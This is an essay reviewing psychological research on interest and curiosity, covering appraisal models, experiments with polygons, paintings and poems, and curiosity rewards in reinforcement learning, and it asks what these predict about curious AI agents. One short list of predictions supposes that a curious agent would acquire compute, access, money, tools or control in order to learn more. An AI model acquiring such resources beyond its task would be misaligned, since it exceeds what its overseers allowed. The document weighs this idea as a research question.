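# What human interest research predicts about curiosity-driven AI agents

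## Curiosity in people and curiosity rewards in machines

Curiosity is the desire for information for its own sake. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals since the mid-twentieth century. Since the early 1990s, AI researchers have built programs that earn a numerical reward for encountering something new, making a wrong prediction, or learning. Researchers often call these programs curious. If an artificial agent is curious in roughly the way people are, research on what people find interesting might help predict what a capable agent would seek out and what it would ignore. Whether that inference works depends on how closely the quantity engineers reward resembles the state psychologists measure.

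### Interest and curiosity

Psychologists distinguish interest from curiosity, a closely related state. Interest is the emotion that goes with attending to something, exploring it and learning about it. Someone absorbed in a film about octopuses feels interest. If they pause the film to find out how many hearts an octopus has, they are curious.

Noba's *Knowledge Emotions*, an online textbook chapter, treats interest as an emotion and explains it with appraisal theories. These theories hold that a person's quick evaluation of an event, called an appraisal, causes the emotion, because if events caused emotions directly, everyone would feel the same thing about the same event. In the best-known account of interest, people feel interested when they judge that something is new or complex and that they are able to understand it.

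Researchers disagree about whether interest and curiosity are one state or two. In *Are curiosity and situational interest different?*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2023) argue that they are distinct. They asked 219 sixth graders in Seoul how often they had felt enjoyment, novelty, uncertainty and surprise in science class, and how curious and how interested the class made them. Enjoyment was most strongly associated with interest, and novelty with curiosity. Uncertainty and surprise were associated only with curiosity. However, curiosity and interest still overlapped substantially, with scores correlating at .69, and a survey taken at one point in the school year cannot establish causation.

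Tang, Renninger and colleagues (2022), in *The differences and similarities between curiosity and interest*, pooled 24 earlier studies and found an average correlation of .53 between the two, with individual results ranging from −.32 to .98. Much of that spread probably comes from the questionnaires. One scale meant to measure science curiosity, for example, includes the statement "Science magazines and stories are interesting". For a more direct measure, the team also prompted 59 Helsinki students on their phones several times a day to report what they were feeling. Students felt interested 89% of the time when they were curious, but curious only 55% of the time when they were interested. Tang and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a special case of interest. The difference between those two percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because students reported interest more often overall,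 in about 71% of responses, against 44% for curiosity. It is more informative to compare the 89% with the overall rate of 71%. Pekrun (2019), in *The murky distinction between curiosity and interest*, reaches the same view from how people ordinarily use the words. On that analysis, curiosity requires a person to recognise a gap in their information, expect that they may be able to close it, and want to do so for its own sake, whereas interest covers any engagement that a person finds rewarding in itself.

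Researchers do not agree on how to use "curiosity" and "interest", so they choose their own definitions. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) reserves "curiosity" for wanting knowledge that serves no further goal, and "interest" for enjoying knowledge once a person has it. Here, "curiosity" has the same meaning as in that paper, but "interest" has the wider meaning given above, which includes exploring as well as enjoying. The difference matters because some of the best evidence about people concerns interest, while the engineers borrowed the word "curiosity".

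### Novelty, surprise, uncertainty and complexity

Both literatures use four further terms that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, separate some of them with the example of an unfamiliar flag outside a neighbour's house. When someone first notices the flag, it is novel, and they are also uncertain what it stands for. If they forget to look it up and walk past it again the next day, the flag is no longer novel, but they are still uncertain. They should be less curious on the second day if novelty alone drives curiosity, but just as curious as before if uncertainty alone drives it.

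The same street can illustrate surprise and complexity. Suppose the neighbour has flown the national flag every day for ten years and one morning flies the flag of the country next door. Everyone knows that flag, so it is not novel, but it is surprising because passers-by expected a different one. Complexity is how much there is to take in. A flag crowded with shields, animals and mottoes is more complex than a plain tricolour, even on the hundredth viewing. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Oudeyer and Kaplan quote at length in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, pointed out that someone who has seen one part of a complex pattern is still uncertain about the rest. Berlyne called novelty, surprise, complexity and related properties "collative" because each depends on comparing one piece of information with another.

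A designer who wants a curious machine has to choose whether it should detect novelty or surprise. The distinction can seem minor in people, since a new thing is usually also unexpected, but Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) observe in *Novelty or Surprise?* that the two require different mechanisms. To detect novelty, a system has to search a memory of what it has already encountered, while to detect surprise, it needs a predictor and a way to compare predictions with what happened.

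### Why designers reward a machine for exploring

In AI, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment and observes the results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that uses curiosity rewards, the agent also receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time. At first, the agent does not know which actions bring reward. It has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration, and eventually use what it has found, which is called exploitation.

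An agent that learns only from rewards has nothing to learn from until it reaches one, so it struggles when rewards are rare. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which people and simulated agents moved between 61 locations by choosing one of three actions at each. The route to a reward ran through six locations in order. At each of the six, one action led a step forward, one led into a trap whose only exit went back to the start, and the third made no progress. Nothing along the way gave a reward or showed that they were getting closer. An agent that acts at random is as likely to fall into a trap as to advance at each step, so it reaches the reward without falling into a trap about once in 64 attempts. On a thirty-step route, the chance would be about one in a billion.

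A curiosity reward gives the agent feedback when the task reward does not. The designer adds a second number, which the program computes from the agent's own experience. It is high when, for example, the agent reaches a location it has rarely visited. The reward for reaching the traps soon falls as they become familiar, but the unexplored part of the route still yields a high reward, so the agent is rewarded for continuing long before it finds the goal. Designers can add this number to the task reward or use it alone; *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) describes both arrangements. The literature calls such rewards intrinsic and task rewards extrinsic.

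Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) describes how the researcher Varun Kompella programmed a humanoid robot at Ruhr University Bochum to earn reward for learning. At first the robot rocked and clenched its fists, and it learned something about its own body from almost every movement. When it stopped learning from these movements, it stopped earning reward. Then it knocked over a plastic cup by chance. This was new, so it earned reward, and the program calculated that similar movements near the cup were the most likely to earn more. The robot eventually learned to pick up the cup, carry it across the table and drop it in a particular spot, which was the task Kompella had intended. The article notes that the robot had few other options, since it was fixed to the floor with one cup in reach.

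The idea of a curiosity reward came from psychology. Oudeyer and Kaplan recount that psychologists in the 1950s tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger, but met the objection that an animal does not explore to correct a bodily deficit. Berlyne and others turned instead to the properties of the thing explored. The earliest computational model that Oudeyer and Kaplan list is by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, from 1991. Barto and colleagues describe a proposal by Schmidhuber and collaborators to give an agent a "curiosity reward" based on how much each observation changed its beliefs. Such an agent gets "bored" both where it has already learned everything and where there is no regularity to learn. The second case matters because random input, such as static on a television, can occupy some other curious agents indefinitely.

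Roboticists took up the idea next. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, describe an influential design from 2007 in which one module learns to predict the results of the robot's movements and another tracks how fast those predictions are improving. The robot favours the movements whose predictions are improving fastest, and it moves from simple activities to harder ones without anyone scheduling the order. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network of many layers picks the actions, let researchers apply curiosity rewards to much larger problems. The IMAGINE system of 2020 invents goals by recombining phrases it has heard, and MAGELLAN, from 2025, uses a large language model and picks the goals on which it predicts the most progress. Curiosity rewards seem to help, at least when they are based on learning. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022),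 in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, report that a growing number of studies find that agents with such a reward learn faster and more robustly, especially in unknown environments that offer no explicit reward.

### Training reward, acquired motive and useful information

Someone who calls an AI system curious may be making any of three claims, and people often switch between these claims when they argue about curious AI.

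The simplest claim is that the designers trained the system with a curiosity reward, which is a fact about its history. The reward is a number that the learning algorithm used to adjust the system. In many cases the designers can delete the code that computes it after training, and the trained network will go on acting without it.

A stronger claim is that the system came out of training with a lasting motive, a general tendency to investigate what it does not know. Training with a curiosity reward might produce such a motive, or it might produce only the particular skills that exploring happened to teach. Suppose Kompella had switched off the reward, stopped all further learning, and replaced the cup on the table with a toy car. A robot with the motive would investigate the car, while a robot with only the skills would repeat its cup-lifting movements. Both robots could have had the same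 training, so one could tell them apart only by testing them in unfamiliar surroundings with the reward switched off.

Human curiosity is some evidence that selection can instil a motive to seek knowledge. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* (2015) suggests that intrinsic motives may have evolved because the knowledge they gather later helps with survival and reproduction. People want to know things with no thought of survival, so the motive differs from the criterion that shaped it. However, evolution and machine training differ in many ways, so the comparison shows that the outcome is possible but not that it is likely. In some designs, reward and motive are also hard to separate. The 2007 robot keeps computing its curiosity reward while it acts and uses it to choose its next movement, so the reward functions much as a motive would for as long as that module runs.

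The remaining claim is that the system seeks information because it helps with something else. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the difference with mathematics homework. One child works hard for fear of punishment, another in the hope of a good job, and a third because the problems are fun. All three learn the mathematics, but only the third does it for its own sake. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for delivering parcels will still consult a map. The value of information is how much the map can be expected to improve the agent's decisions about its other goals. This suggests that we can tell useful information-seeking from curiosity by checking whether the agent keeps searching once the answer can no longer change any decision.

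Modirshanechi and colleagues built something close to that test into their experiment. Participants knew that the environment held three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Those who first found the 2-franc goal had a financial reason to keep looking, unlike those who had found the 4-franc goal. The 2-franc group searched longer, as the value of information would suggest. But some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring, although it took time and they had nothing to gain. The two kinds of motive are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Desvaux and colleagues note that they often blend, as when a pupil enjoys a topic that is also on the exam.

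The claims require different evidence. A finding about agents trained with a curiosity reward in a video game does not show that a deployed system would have a lasting appetite for novelty. The argument that capable agents will gather information because it helps with almost any goal does not require the agents to be curious.

Three predictions about curious agents can be set against the human research:

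- A curious agent will seek out information, and will also acquire the compute, access, money, tools or control that let it obtain more.
- Things that are new or unpredictable, but teach nothing useful, will distract a curious agent from its task.
- A curious agent will explore more safely than an agent that tries things at random, because, like an interested person, it will favour what it can understand and deal with.

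## What makes things interesting: novelty and the ability to understand

The prediction that a curious agent will explore safely depends on the claim that people are interested in new things mainly when they think they can understand them. Psychologists had good evidence about novelty decades before they had much about understanding.

### Berlyne and the arousal theory

Daniel Berlyne spent much of the 1950s and 1960s measuring how "collative" properties such as novelty and complexity affect exploration. In one experiment, adults shown two figures side by side spent more time looking at the more complex or irregular one. Berlyne also found that people tended to look longest at the things they rated most interesting (Turner, 2006, *Comparing Two Appraisal Models of Interest*). Bechtel found a related pattern in a museum, using a device that tracked visitors' footsteps without their knowledge.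 The longer visitors stood in front of a work, the higher they tended to rank it.

Berlyne argued that people's response to novelty and complexity follows an inverted U, peaking at moderate levels. For example, a tune with a few surprises is better than a single repeated note or a stream of random notes. The curve describes liking more accurately than interest. In several experiments, people found moderately complex patterns the most pleasing, but their interest ratings kept rising with complexity and levelled off or fell only for much more complex patterns.

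Berlyne explained the curve in terms of arousal, meaning how alert and activated the brain and body are. In his theory, novelty and complexity raise arousal. A small rise activates a reward system in the brain and feels good. A larger rise also activates an aversion system, whose effect eventually outweighs the reward, so beyond some point extra novelty feels worse.

Psychologists have mostly abandoned this explanation. It treats arousal as a single quantity, but the psychophysiologist John Lacey pointed out in 1967 that heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity often change independently and can move in opposite directions. The theory also cannot explain why one highly aroused person is fascinated and another is frightened or baffled, or why the same painting interests one visitor and bores the next. But Berlyne's observations did not depend on the theory, and they have held up better.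 Novelty and complexity still predict what people look at and what they call interesting.

### Two appraisals and four combinations

The psychologist Paul Silvia explained interest by two appraisals, or judgements, instead of by arousal. The first, called novelty–complexity, is the judgement that something is new, unexpected, complex or unfamiliar. The second is the judgement that one is able to understand it, which is a form of coping potential, the appraisal that one can deal with an event. Surprise, according to Noba, requires only that an event be unexpected, whether or not the person can make sense of it.

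Judgements about whether something is new and whether one can understand it can combine in four ways. A good club player shown an unusual chess position from a grandmaster's game has never seen it but thinks they could work out what is going on, so they are interested. Someone who learned the rules last week finds the position just as new but can't make sense of it, so they are confused.

The starting position is familiar to both players and easy to understand, so neither finds it interesting or confusing. The remaining combination is something familiar that a person does not understand, such as a standard opening that the beginner has memorised without knowing the reason for any of the moves. According to the model, this should not produce much interest or confusion either, because both emotions require novelty.

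That last prediction is less secure than the others. The unfamiliar flag in Liquin and Lombrozo's example is no longer new on the second day, but a passer-by who still doesn't know what it stands for may well remain curious. Silvia's model can partly explain this, since novelty–complexity covers complexity as well as newness, and a thing can stay complex long after it becomes familiar. But that makes it harder to tell whether newness or complexity is causing the interest.

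People sometimes persist when they are confused. Silvia describes confusion as a signal that one does not understand what is happening and needs to do something differently, such as trying a new approach, working harder or withdrawing. In an experiment described in Noba, two virtual tutors taught students about research methods and sometimes contradicted each other. The contradictions confused the students, but those who had to work through them were better at applying what they had learned to new problems. Interest and confusion can therefore lead to similar behaviour, at least for a while, even though the model separates them clearly.

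The two appraisals also offer a different explanation of the inverted U. As a thing becomes more complex, people rate it higher on novelty–complexity but feel less able to understand it. Suppose, for illustration, that complexity runs from 0 to 10, that a novice's sense of understanding is 10 minus the complexity, and that interest is complexity multiplied by understanding. The novice's interest is 9 at a complexity of 1, rises to 25 at a complexity of 5, and falls back to 9 at a complexity of 9. If an expert's understanding falls only half as fast, the expert's interest keeps rising until it reaches 50 at a complexity of 10. On this account, the level of complexity that a person finds most interesting depends on what they already know. The arousal theory had no comparable way to predict where a given person's peak would be.

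### Silvia's four experiments

Silvia tested the model in *What Is Interesting?* (2005), using polygons, a poem and experimental art. Turner, whose thesis Silvia supervised, describes the designs.

In the first experiment, 76 people viewed 22 randomly generated polygons, ranging from a simple 4-sided shape to a jagged one with 160 sides. Some people chose the polygon they found most interesting, and others chose the one they found most enjoyable. Participants also rated their ability to understand complex art. Among those choosing the most interesting polygon, people who felt more able chose more complex ones, with a correlation of .36. Among those choosing the most enjoyable polygon, self-rated ability did not predict the complexity of their choice.

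This fits the model, but a correlation of .36 means that appraised ability accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the complexity of the polygons people chose. The correlation also doesn't establish the cause, since people who like complicated things might both choose complicated polygons and come to think of themselves as good at understanding complicated art.

The second experiment dealt with that problem by changing how well people understood a poem. Silvia gave 32 people Scott MacLeod's obscure poem "The Whitest Parts of the Body" and told one group that it was about sharks, while the other group got no help. The readers with the hint found the poem more interesting by 0.78 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as a fairly large effect. They also felt more able to understand it, and this feeling statistically accounted for the difference in interest.

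The poem experiment is the most important of the four because it is the only one that manipulated understanding. It was also the smallest, with 32 readers, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the one Silvia found. The hint that the poem was about sharks may have made it more interesting to readers who still could not follow it, because many people are interested in sharks. The mediation result counts against this explanation, but 32 readers are too few to rule it out.

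If understanding matters because it lets people deal with complexity, it should matter less when there is little to understand. In the third experiment, 77 people rated pictures, half of them simple and half complex. People's ability to understand the pictures correlated with their interest at .41 for the complex pictures, but was essentially unrelated to it for the simple ones (−.09). This is good evidence that the two appraisals work together. If people just preferred whatever was easiest to understand, the correlation should have been positive for simple pictures too.

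In the fourth experiment, Silvia measured behaviour by timing how long 38 people chose to look at each polygon. Those who felt able to understand complex art spent the longest on the complex polygons. However, Silvia had told participants to base their viewing time on how interesting each polygon was, so the viewing times were close to being another interest rating.

The four experiments had only 223 participants in total, and research of this kind has relied heavily on university students, most of them women. Participants examined the polygons, pictures and poem for seconds or minutes, and whether they understood them had no consequences.

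Studies of longer and more ordinary material provide some support. A passage by Silvia in the blog post *what makes something interesting* (2010) describes educational research on why readers find some texts more interesting than others. The best predictors fall into two groups. One includes novelty, vividness, complexity and surprise, and the other includes coherence, concreteness and ease of processing. These groups correspond fairly well to novelty–complexity and the ability to understand.

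### Following the same person across many pictures

Much of this evidence comes from comparing different people, which can be misleading. If people who feel able to understand art also tend to be more interested in it, that could be because understanding a picture makes it interesting, or because enthusiastic people give high ratings to everything. The model concerns whether the same person is more interested in the pictures they find new and understandable than in the other pictures they see.

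To test this, researchers show each person many pictures, measure how well the appraisals predict that person's interest, and then average the results across people. The analysis compares each picture with the person's own average, so someone who rates everything highly no longer distorts the result. Silvia used this method in another 2005 study, in which people rated more than 30 pieces of abstract art. Turner reports that both appraisals strongly predicted interest within individuals, although the strength of the relationship varied from person to person.

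Turner ran two further experiments of this kind with students at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. In the first, 77 students rated 13 printed paintings on seven-point scales. Their interest was about 0.40 points higher for each extra point they gave a painting on novelty–complexity, and about 0.21 points higher for each extra point on understanding. In the second, 83 students rated 20 paintings on a computer screen using nine-point scales, and the differences were 0.31 and 0.10 points. Each estimate was made with the other appraisal held constant, so both seem to contribute separately, but novelty–complexity mattered two or three times as much.

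These results still rely on people reporting both their appraisals and their emotions, usually one after the other. Someone absorbed in a painting might decide afterwards that they must have understood it. People may also be unaware of some of their appraisals, as Turner acknowledges. The within-person method removes the problem of enthusiastic raters, but only an experiment like the one with the poem can show that understanding came before interest.

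A more independent test gave mixed results. In *Interest and Confusion*, Audrin and Coppin (2022) asked 121 adults to read 44 short German sentences, half of them food metaphors and half literal equivalents. The participants rated how interested and how confused each sentence made them, and rated the metaphors for complexity, familiarity, importance and ease of understanding. As Silvia's model predicts, when people felt more able to understand a sentence (higher coping potential), they were more interested and less confused. They were both more interested and more confused when a sentence was more novel, which also fits the model.

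More complex sentences were more confusing but not more interesting. This might be because the material was so simple. One metaphor was the equivalent of "she gazed at him sweetly", and someone who finds that complex has probably failed to understand it. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about combining novelty and complexity into one appraisal. People may be interested in what is new without being interested in everything that is complicated, and researchers who average the two ratings cannot detect the difference.

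Audrin and Coppin also found that a sentence's importance to the reader predicted interest more strongly than novelty or understanding did. Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, compared models in four studies with 993 participants. They concluded that two appraisals are suitable for explaining interest in simple stimuli, but that a model with more appraisals may be better for interest in everyday life, so the reliance on polygons and paintings is a more serious limitation than it may seem.

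### Why nothing interests everyone

Appraisal theories imply that people will often disagree about what is interesting. Audrin and Coppin, drawing on earlier work on emotion, explain that people can appraise the same thing differently and can also respond differently to the same appraisal.

People appraise things differently partly because they know different amounts about them. Noba describes a study in which people watched short clips from films submitted to a local festival. Some were experts, such as professors and graduate students of film, and the rest were casual viewers. Compared with the casual viewers, the experts were far more interested in the clips and far less confused by them. Another study found the same pattern among experts and novices viewing experimental visual art.

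The experts' greater interest is slightly surprising, because they had presumably seen many more unusual films than the novices, so the clips should have been less new to them. The clips may have been strange enough to be new to everyone, so that the groups differed mainly in how well they understood them. If so, novices might be more interested than experts in a conventional thriller, which novices can follow easily and which resembles many films experts have already seen. The comparison also cannot show that expertise caused the interest, because people who find odd films interesting are more likely to become film professors.

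People who make the same appraisals can still differ in how much each one affects their interest. In *Are the Sources of Interest the Same for Everyone?* (2009), Silvia, Henson and Templin asked people to rate abstract art and analysed the ratings with multilevel mixture models, which look for groups of people whose ratings follow a similar pattern. They found two groups: novelty–complexity had the stronger effect on interest for 68% of people, and the ability to understand had the stronger effect for the other 32%. Two visitors could therefore agree that a sculpture is very strange and fairly hard to follow, but only one of them might find it interesting.

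The people in the larger group also scored higher on traits such as openness to experience and curiosity, which suggests that the groups reflect a real difference between people. But there may not be exactly two kinds of people, because a mixture model can divide people into groups even when they differ only by degree, as one could divide a population into tall and short. The percentages also describe responses to abstract art, and the same person might care more about novelty in paintings and more about comprehension in a book on tax law.

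Differences in personality also affect behaviour outside the laboratory. According to Noba, people high in curiosity and openness ask more questions in class, own and read more books, and eat a wider range of foods. People low in curiosity prefer what they already know.

To use the model to predict what someone will find interesting, one also has to know what they have already encountered, what they think they can understand, and how much novelty and understanding each matter to them. The same would be true of an artificial agent whose interest depended on the same two appraisals. If it had read most of the internet, it would find different things new, and different things understandable, from any human being.

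### Interesting things need not be pleasant

People often call something interesting when they mean that they like it. Some psychologists have also treated interest as a pleasant emotion. According to Silvia's review *Interest* (2008), one of the field's central questions is whether interest is just another name for happiness. If the two were the same, one could predict what interests people by finding out what they enjoy.

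In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth published the first appraisal model of interest, which gave pleasantness a central role. They asked people to remember feeling each of 15 emotions and to rate those experiences on six dimensions. People remembered interest as pleasant, effortful and absorbing, with moderate certainty about what was happening. Turner objects that this method may reveal people's beliefs about emotions more than the emotions themselves. Someone asked to remember being interested will probably think of a hobby or a good book rather than a car crash.

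Turner therefore measured people's interest while they were looking at things, including some that nobody was likely to enjoy. The 13 paintings in the first experiment included calm scenes by Monet, Degas and Seurat, and disturbing ones such as Goya's picture of Saturn devouring his children. If interest requires pleasantness, the disturbing paintings should not have been interesting.

*Must Interesting Things Be Pleasant?* (Turner and Silvia, 2006) found that students' interest in a painting was almost completely unrelated to their enjoyment of it. Paintings that they rated as more disturbing tended to be more interesting and much less enjoyable. More novel and complex paintings were also more interesting but less enjoyable.

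In the thesis's second experiment, however, students tended to be more interested in the paintings they enjoyed more, and they enjoyed complex paintings slightly more than simple ones. Turner responds that Berlyne had already found interest and pleasure to be positively related in some studies and negatively related in others.

Changes to the paintings and questions may explain some of the difference. Several of the calm paintings in the second experiment were detailed harbour scenes by artists such as Claude Lorrain and Caspar David Friedrich, so they were both complex and pleasant. The first experiment measured enjoyment partly by having people rate how cheerful or sad a painting was, so a painting of a man eating his child was almost certain to score low. In the second, people rated how enjoyable each picture was. The first experiment also measured novelty and complexity together, while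 the second measured only complexity.

Turner again concludes from the second experiment that more disturbing paintings were more interesting, but the analysis showed this only among paintings that a student enjoyed equally. Disturbing paintings were also less enjoyable, and less enjoyable paintings were less interesting. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that this lower enjoyment may nearly have cancelled out the added interest, leaving disturbing paintings about as interesting as the rest overall. That would still be a problem for a theory on which interest depends on pleasantness, but it would not mean that people were especially drawn to disturbing things.

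The viewing times are more convincing. Students in the second experiment, who did not know they were being timed, looked longer at paintings they found more interesting. Enjoyment had no detectable effect on viewing time once interest was taken into account. These viewing times are also better behavioural evidence than those in Silvia's polygon experiment, where participants were following an instruction. Interest seems to keep people looking, whatever its exact relationship with pleasure.

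People can be interested in horrible things, so we should not assume that they will like, approve of or want to protect whatever interests them. However, the experiments used pictures in a quiet laboratory, where a disturbing scene posed no danger. They do not show how interested people would be if the danger were real.

### How interest fades and renews itself

People explore something because it is new and they think they can understand it. Once they understand it, it is no longer new, and they often lose interest. But what they have learned may help them understand other things that previously made no sense. For this reason, Silvia calls interest "self-propelling" in a passage quoted in *what makes something interesting*.

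Someone who hears an unfamiliar bird in the garden might spend a week finding out that it is a wren. After that, they may hardly notice the wren, but the dawn chorus, which used to be indistinct noise, now contains one song they know and several others they could learn. In terms of the two appraisals, learning about the wren has made its song less novel and the other songs seem more understandable. The same process could take the chess beginner from confusion about a position to interest, and eventually to boredom. Some curiosity rewards in AI, including those based on learning progress, are designed to decline similarly when there is nothing left to learn.

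The evidence for this cycle is indirect. The poem experiment suggests that a little knowledge can make something more interesting, and comparisons between experts and novices suggest that a lot of knowledge can too. None of these studies followed the same people from confusion to interest and then to loss of interest. The cycle follows naturally from the model and matches common experience, but researchers would need to observe people over weeks or months to know how reliably it happens.

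It might also explain why people have such a fickle emotion at all. Fear helps people escape danger, but an interest in wrens has no obvious immediate benefit. Silvia (2001) argues in *Interest and Interests* that interest has few if any short-term functions, and is useful because it builds a broad store of knowledge and skills over the long term. Noba adds that new things can be unsettling, and that people who always avoided them would learn very little. Interest counteracts that anxiety by making unfamiliar things attractive.

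Silvia also distinguishes this passing emotion from lasting interests, such as birdwatching or chess, which motivate people to keep returning to a subject and become expert in it. A momentary interest can develop into a lasting one if each thing a person learns makes the next seem both new and within reach. Chance probably plays a large part in this. Two people with similar personalities could become absorbed in different subjects because of a chance experience, such as hearing a wren.

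## What coping potential covers, and whether interest needs a goal

In Silvia's experiments, coping potential meant feeling able to understand a polygon, a painting or a poem. In appraisal theory more generally, the term covers much more than understanding. The difference matters a great deal when something new could hurt you, though it hardly matters when you are looking at art in a gallery.

### Understanding something and being able to deal with it

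The psychologist Klaus Scherer's model of emotion, which Erdemli and colleagues use as a guide, divides coping potential into control, power and the potential for adjustment. Control is whether anyone could change an event or its consequences. Power is whether the person has the means to do so, and adjustment is whether they could live with the result. *Interest in Complex Novelty* (Noordewier and van Dijk, 2016) similarly describes coping potential as having the skills, knowledge and resources to deal with an event. Silvia narrows it to comprehensibility.

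Suppose a zoologist wakes up in a small tent with a cobra between them and the only exit. They know the species, how it strikes and what its venom does. Their coping potential is high in Silvia's sense, and the cobra is unexpected, so the two-appraisal model predicts interest. But in the broad sense it is very low, because they can neither leave nor remove the snake. The zoologist may feel some interest, but they will probably act out of fear.

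Suppose a student opens a mathematics journal to a proof they cannot follow. Silvia's model predicts confusion rather than interest, which seems closer to the truth. If coping in the broad sense were enough for interest, the proof should interest them as much as any other unfamiliar thing, because they can close the journal and nothing bad will happen.

To be interested in something new, people probably need both to understand it and to have some confidence that they can deal with it. Experiments with pictures and poems cannot show that both are needed, because the participants are not in danger.

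People who doubt that they can cope with something can change that in three ways: they can learn more, gain more means, or pick something less demanding. Someone who wants to explore a cave, for example, could study a survey of its passages, buy ropes and lamps, or choose an easier cave. There is some evidence that people often start with easier things. The cognitive scientists Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, describe an earlier study in which people free to choose their tasks began with easy ones and gradually moved to harder ones. Gaining more means is the option that could lead a curious agent to seek resources, but studies of polygons and paintings don't show how often people would choose it.

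### Experiments with unfamiliar technology

Noordewier and van Dijk changed people's coping potential in both senses. In their first experiment, 100 Americans looked at pictures of four strange products, including a washing machine that uses dry ice and a swarm of tiny flying robots that clean the house. Some saw each picture with only the product's name. Others also read that the product worked like a familiar one, and briefly how it differed. The comparison raised people's sense of understanding by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale and their interest by 0.37 points. It barely changed how novel or complex the products seemed, which suggests that something can become easier to understand without seeming ordinary.

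The second experiment, with 200 people, separated the comparison from the explanation. One group read only that the robots were similar to a vacuum cleaner, another read only how they worked, a third read both, and a fourth read neither. All three texts increased interest, by between 0.29 and 0.43 standard deviations. The explanation alone increased understanding the most, but the comparison alone increased interest the most, which is odd if understanding drives interest. The comparison also made the products seem more novel, perhaps because people were surprised to hear robot flies compared to a vacuum cleaner, so some of the extra interest may have come from novelty. The differences among the three texts were also small enough to be due to chance.

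In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change coping potential in the broad sense. *The dynamics of surprise and curiosity* (Noordewier, 2016), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, distinguishes understanding a product from feeling able to deal with something one doesn't understand. The researchers asked 103 people to write about a complicated event in their lives, such as an illness or a money problem, that they either had or had not been able to deal with. Everyone then read about three inventions, including a temporary tattoo that reads brain activity and a machine that makes clouds. People who had recalled coping well rated their interest in the inventions higher than those who had recalled coping badly (5.91 against 5.40 out of 7). The two groups differed less in how well they felt they understood the inventions (5.15 against 4.85).

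This is some evidence that feeling generally able to cope makes people more open to strange things. But the experiment had no neutral group, so remembering failure may have lowered interest while remembering success did not raise it. The instructions also asked for events that people had or had not understood, so the experiment did not fully separate the two senses. Reading about a cloud machine is also no more dangerous than looking at a painting.

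### Whether a thing has to matter

Silvia's model leaves out goal relevance, the appraisal that something matters to one's aims or concerns. There is a reasonable case for this. People in Silvia's experiments were interested in random polygons, and it is hard to think of a goal that a polygon with 160 sides would serve. Silvia also argues that interest is useful because it builds broad knowledge. If so, people who were interested only in what their current projects required would miss many facts that turn out to be useful later.

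Silvia nevertheless called for a third appraisal, and *Unpacking the Triggers of Interest in Academic Material* (Connelly, 2010) was partly a response to that call. Connelly had 65 psychology students at Auburn University read an academic text, either in a standard version or one altered to make it more interesting. Students' ratings of goal relevance predicted their interest better than novelty–complexity and coping potential did together.

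Connelly measured goal relevance but did not manipulate it, so students may have decided that the text mattered because they had become interested in it. The altered text increased students' sense of understanding as they read, but the two groups did not differ significantly in interest or in what they learned.

It is also unclear what "relevance" means here. Audrin and Coppin quote Connelly's later definition of goal relevance as a judgement of personal importance in light of one's concerns. That covers both a medical student who needs to learn about kidneys for an exam and a student who just cares about physiology, though only the first needs the information for something else. If importance includes simply caring about a subject, the finding that people are interested in important things is nearly circular, because caring about a subject is much the same as being interested in it.

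In more varied settings, Dukes and colleagues compared a model that used only novelty and coping potential with one that added goal relevance, pleasantness, and whether something violates personal or social norms. They studied 66 people reading passages from *Men Are from Mars, Women Are from Venus*, 200 leaving cinemas, 189 leaving ice-hockey matches, 42 keeping a diary of interesting things for a week, and 496 online participants recalling a recent interesting event. The table gives the change in interest for each extra point on an appraisal, holding the other appraisals in the same model constant.

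| What people rated | Coping potential, two-appraisal model | Coping potential, five-appraisal model | Goal relevance, five-appraisal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages | 0.16 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Films | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Ice-hockey matches | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Diary events | 0.20 | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 |
| Events recalled online | Not significant | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |

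Goal relevance predicted interest in every setting. In the five-appraisal model, coping potential predicted it only at the hockey matches. Dukes and colleagues speculate that fans there felt able to influence the result by cheering, which would be coping potential in the broad sense.

These results seriously challenge the two-appraisal model, but they do not show that understanding is unimportant. The book passages were easy, and Dukes and colleagues acknowledge that coping potential might have mattered more with harder material. Understanding a passage may also make it pleasant to read. If so, holding pleasantness constant removes part of the effect of understanding.

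The way the studies measured coping potential is a bigger problem. For the films, the researchers measured it by asking about complexity, which Silvia's model treats as part of the other appraisal. In the online study, they asked whether human action could have avoided or changed the consequences of the event. Someone fascinated by a solar eclipse would have to answer no, however well they understood it. The online study therefore tested control, and its result has little bearing on Silvia's claim about understanding.

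The online study's evidence for goal relevance has a similar weakness. Every participant described an event they already found interesting, and the researchers measured interest by the intensity of the emotional episode. Events with important consequences tend to produce intense emotions whether or not they are especially interesting. The researchers in the diary study also asked only for interesting things, so neither study can show what distinguishes the interesting parts of a day from the dull ones.

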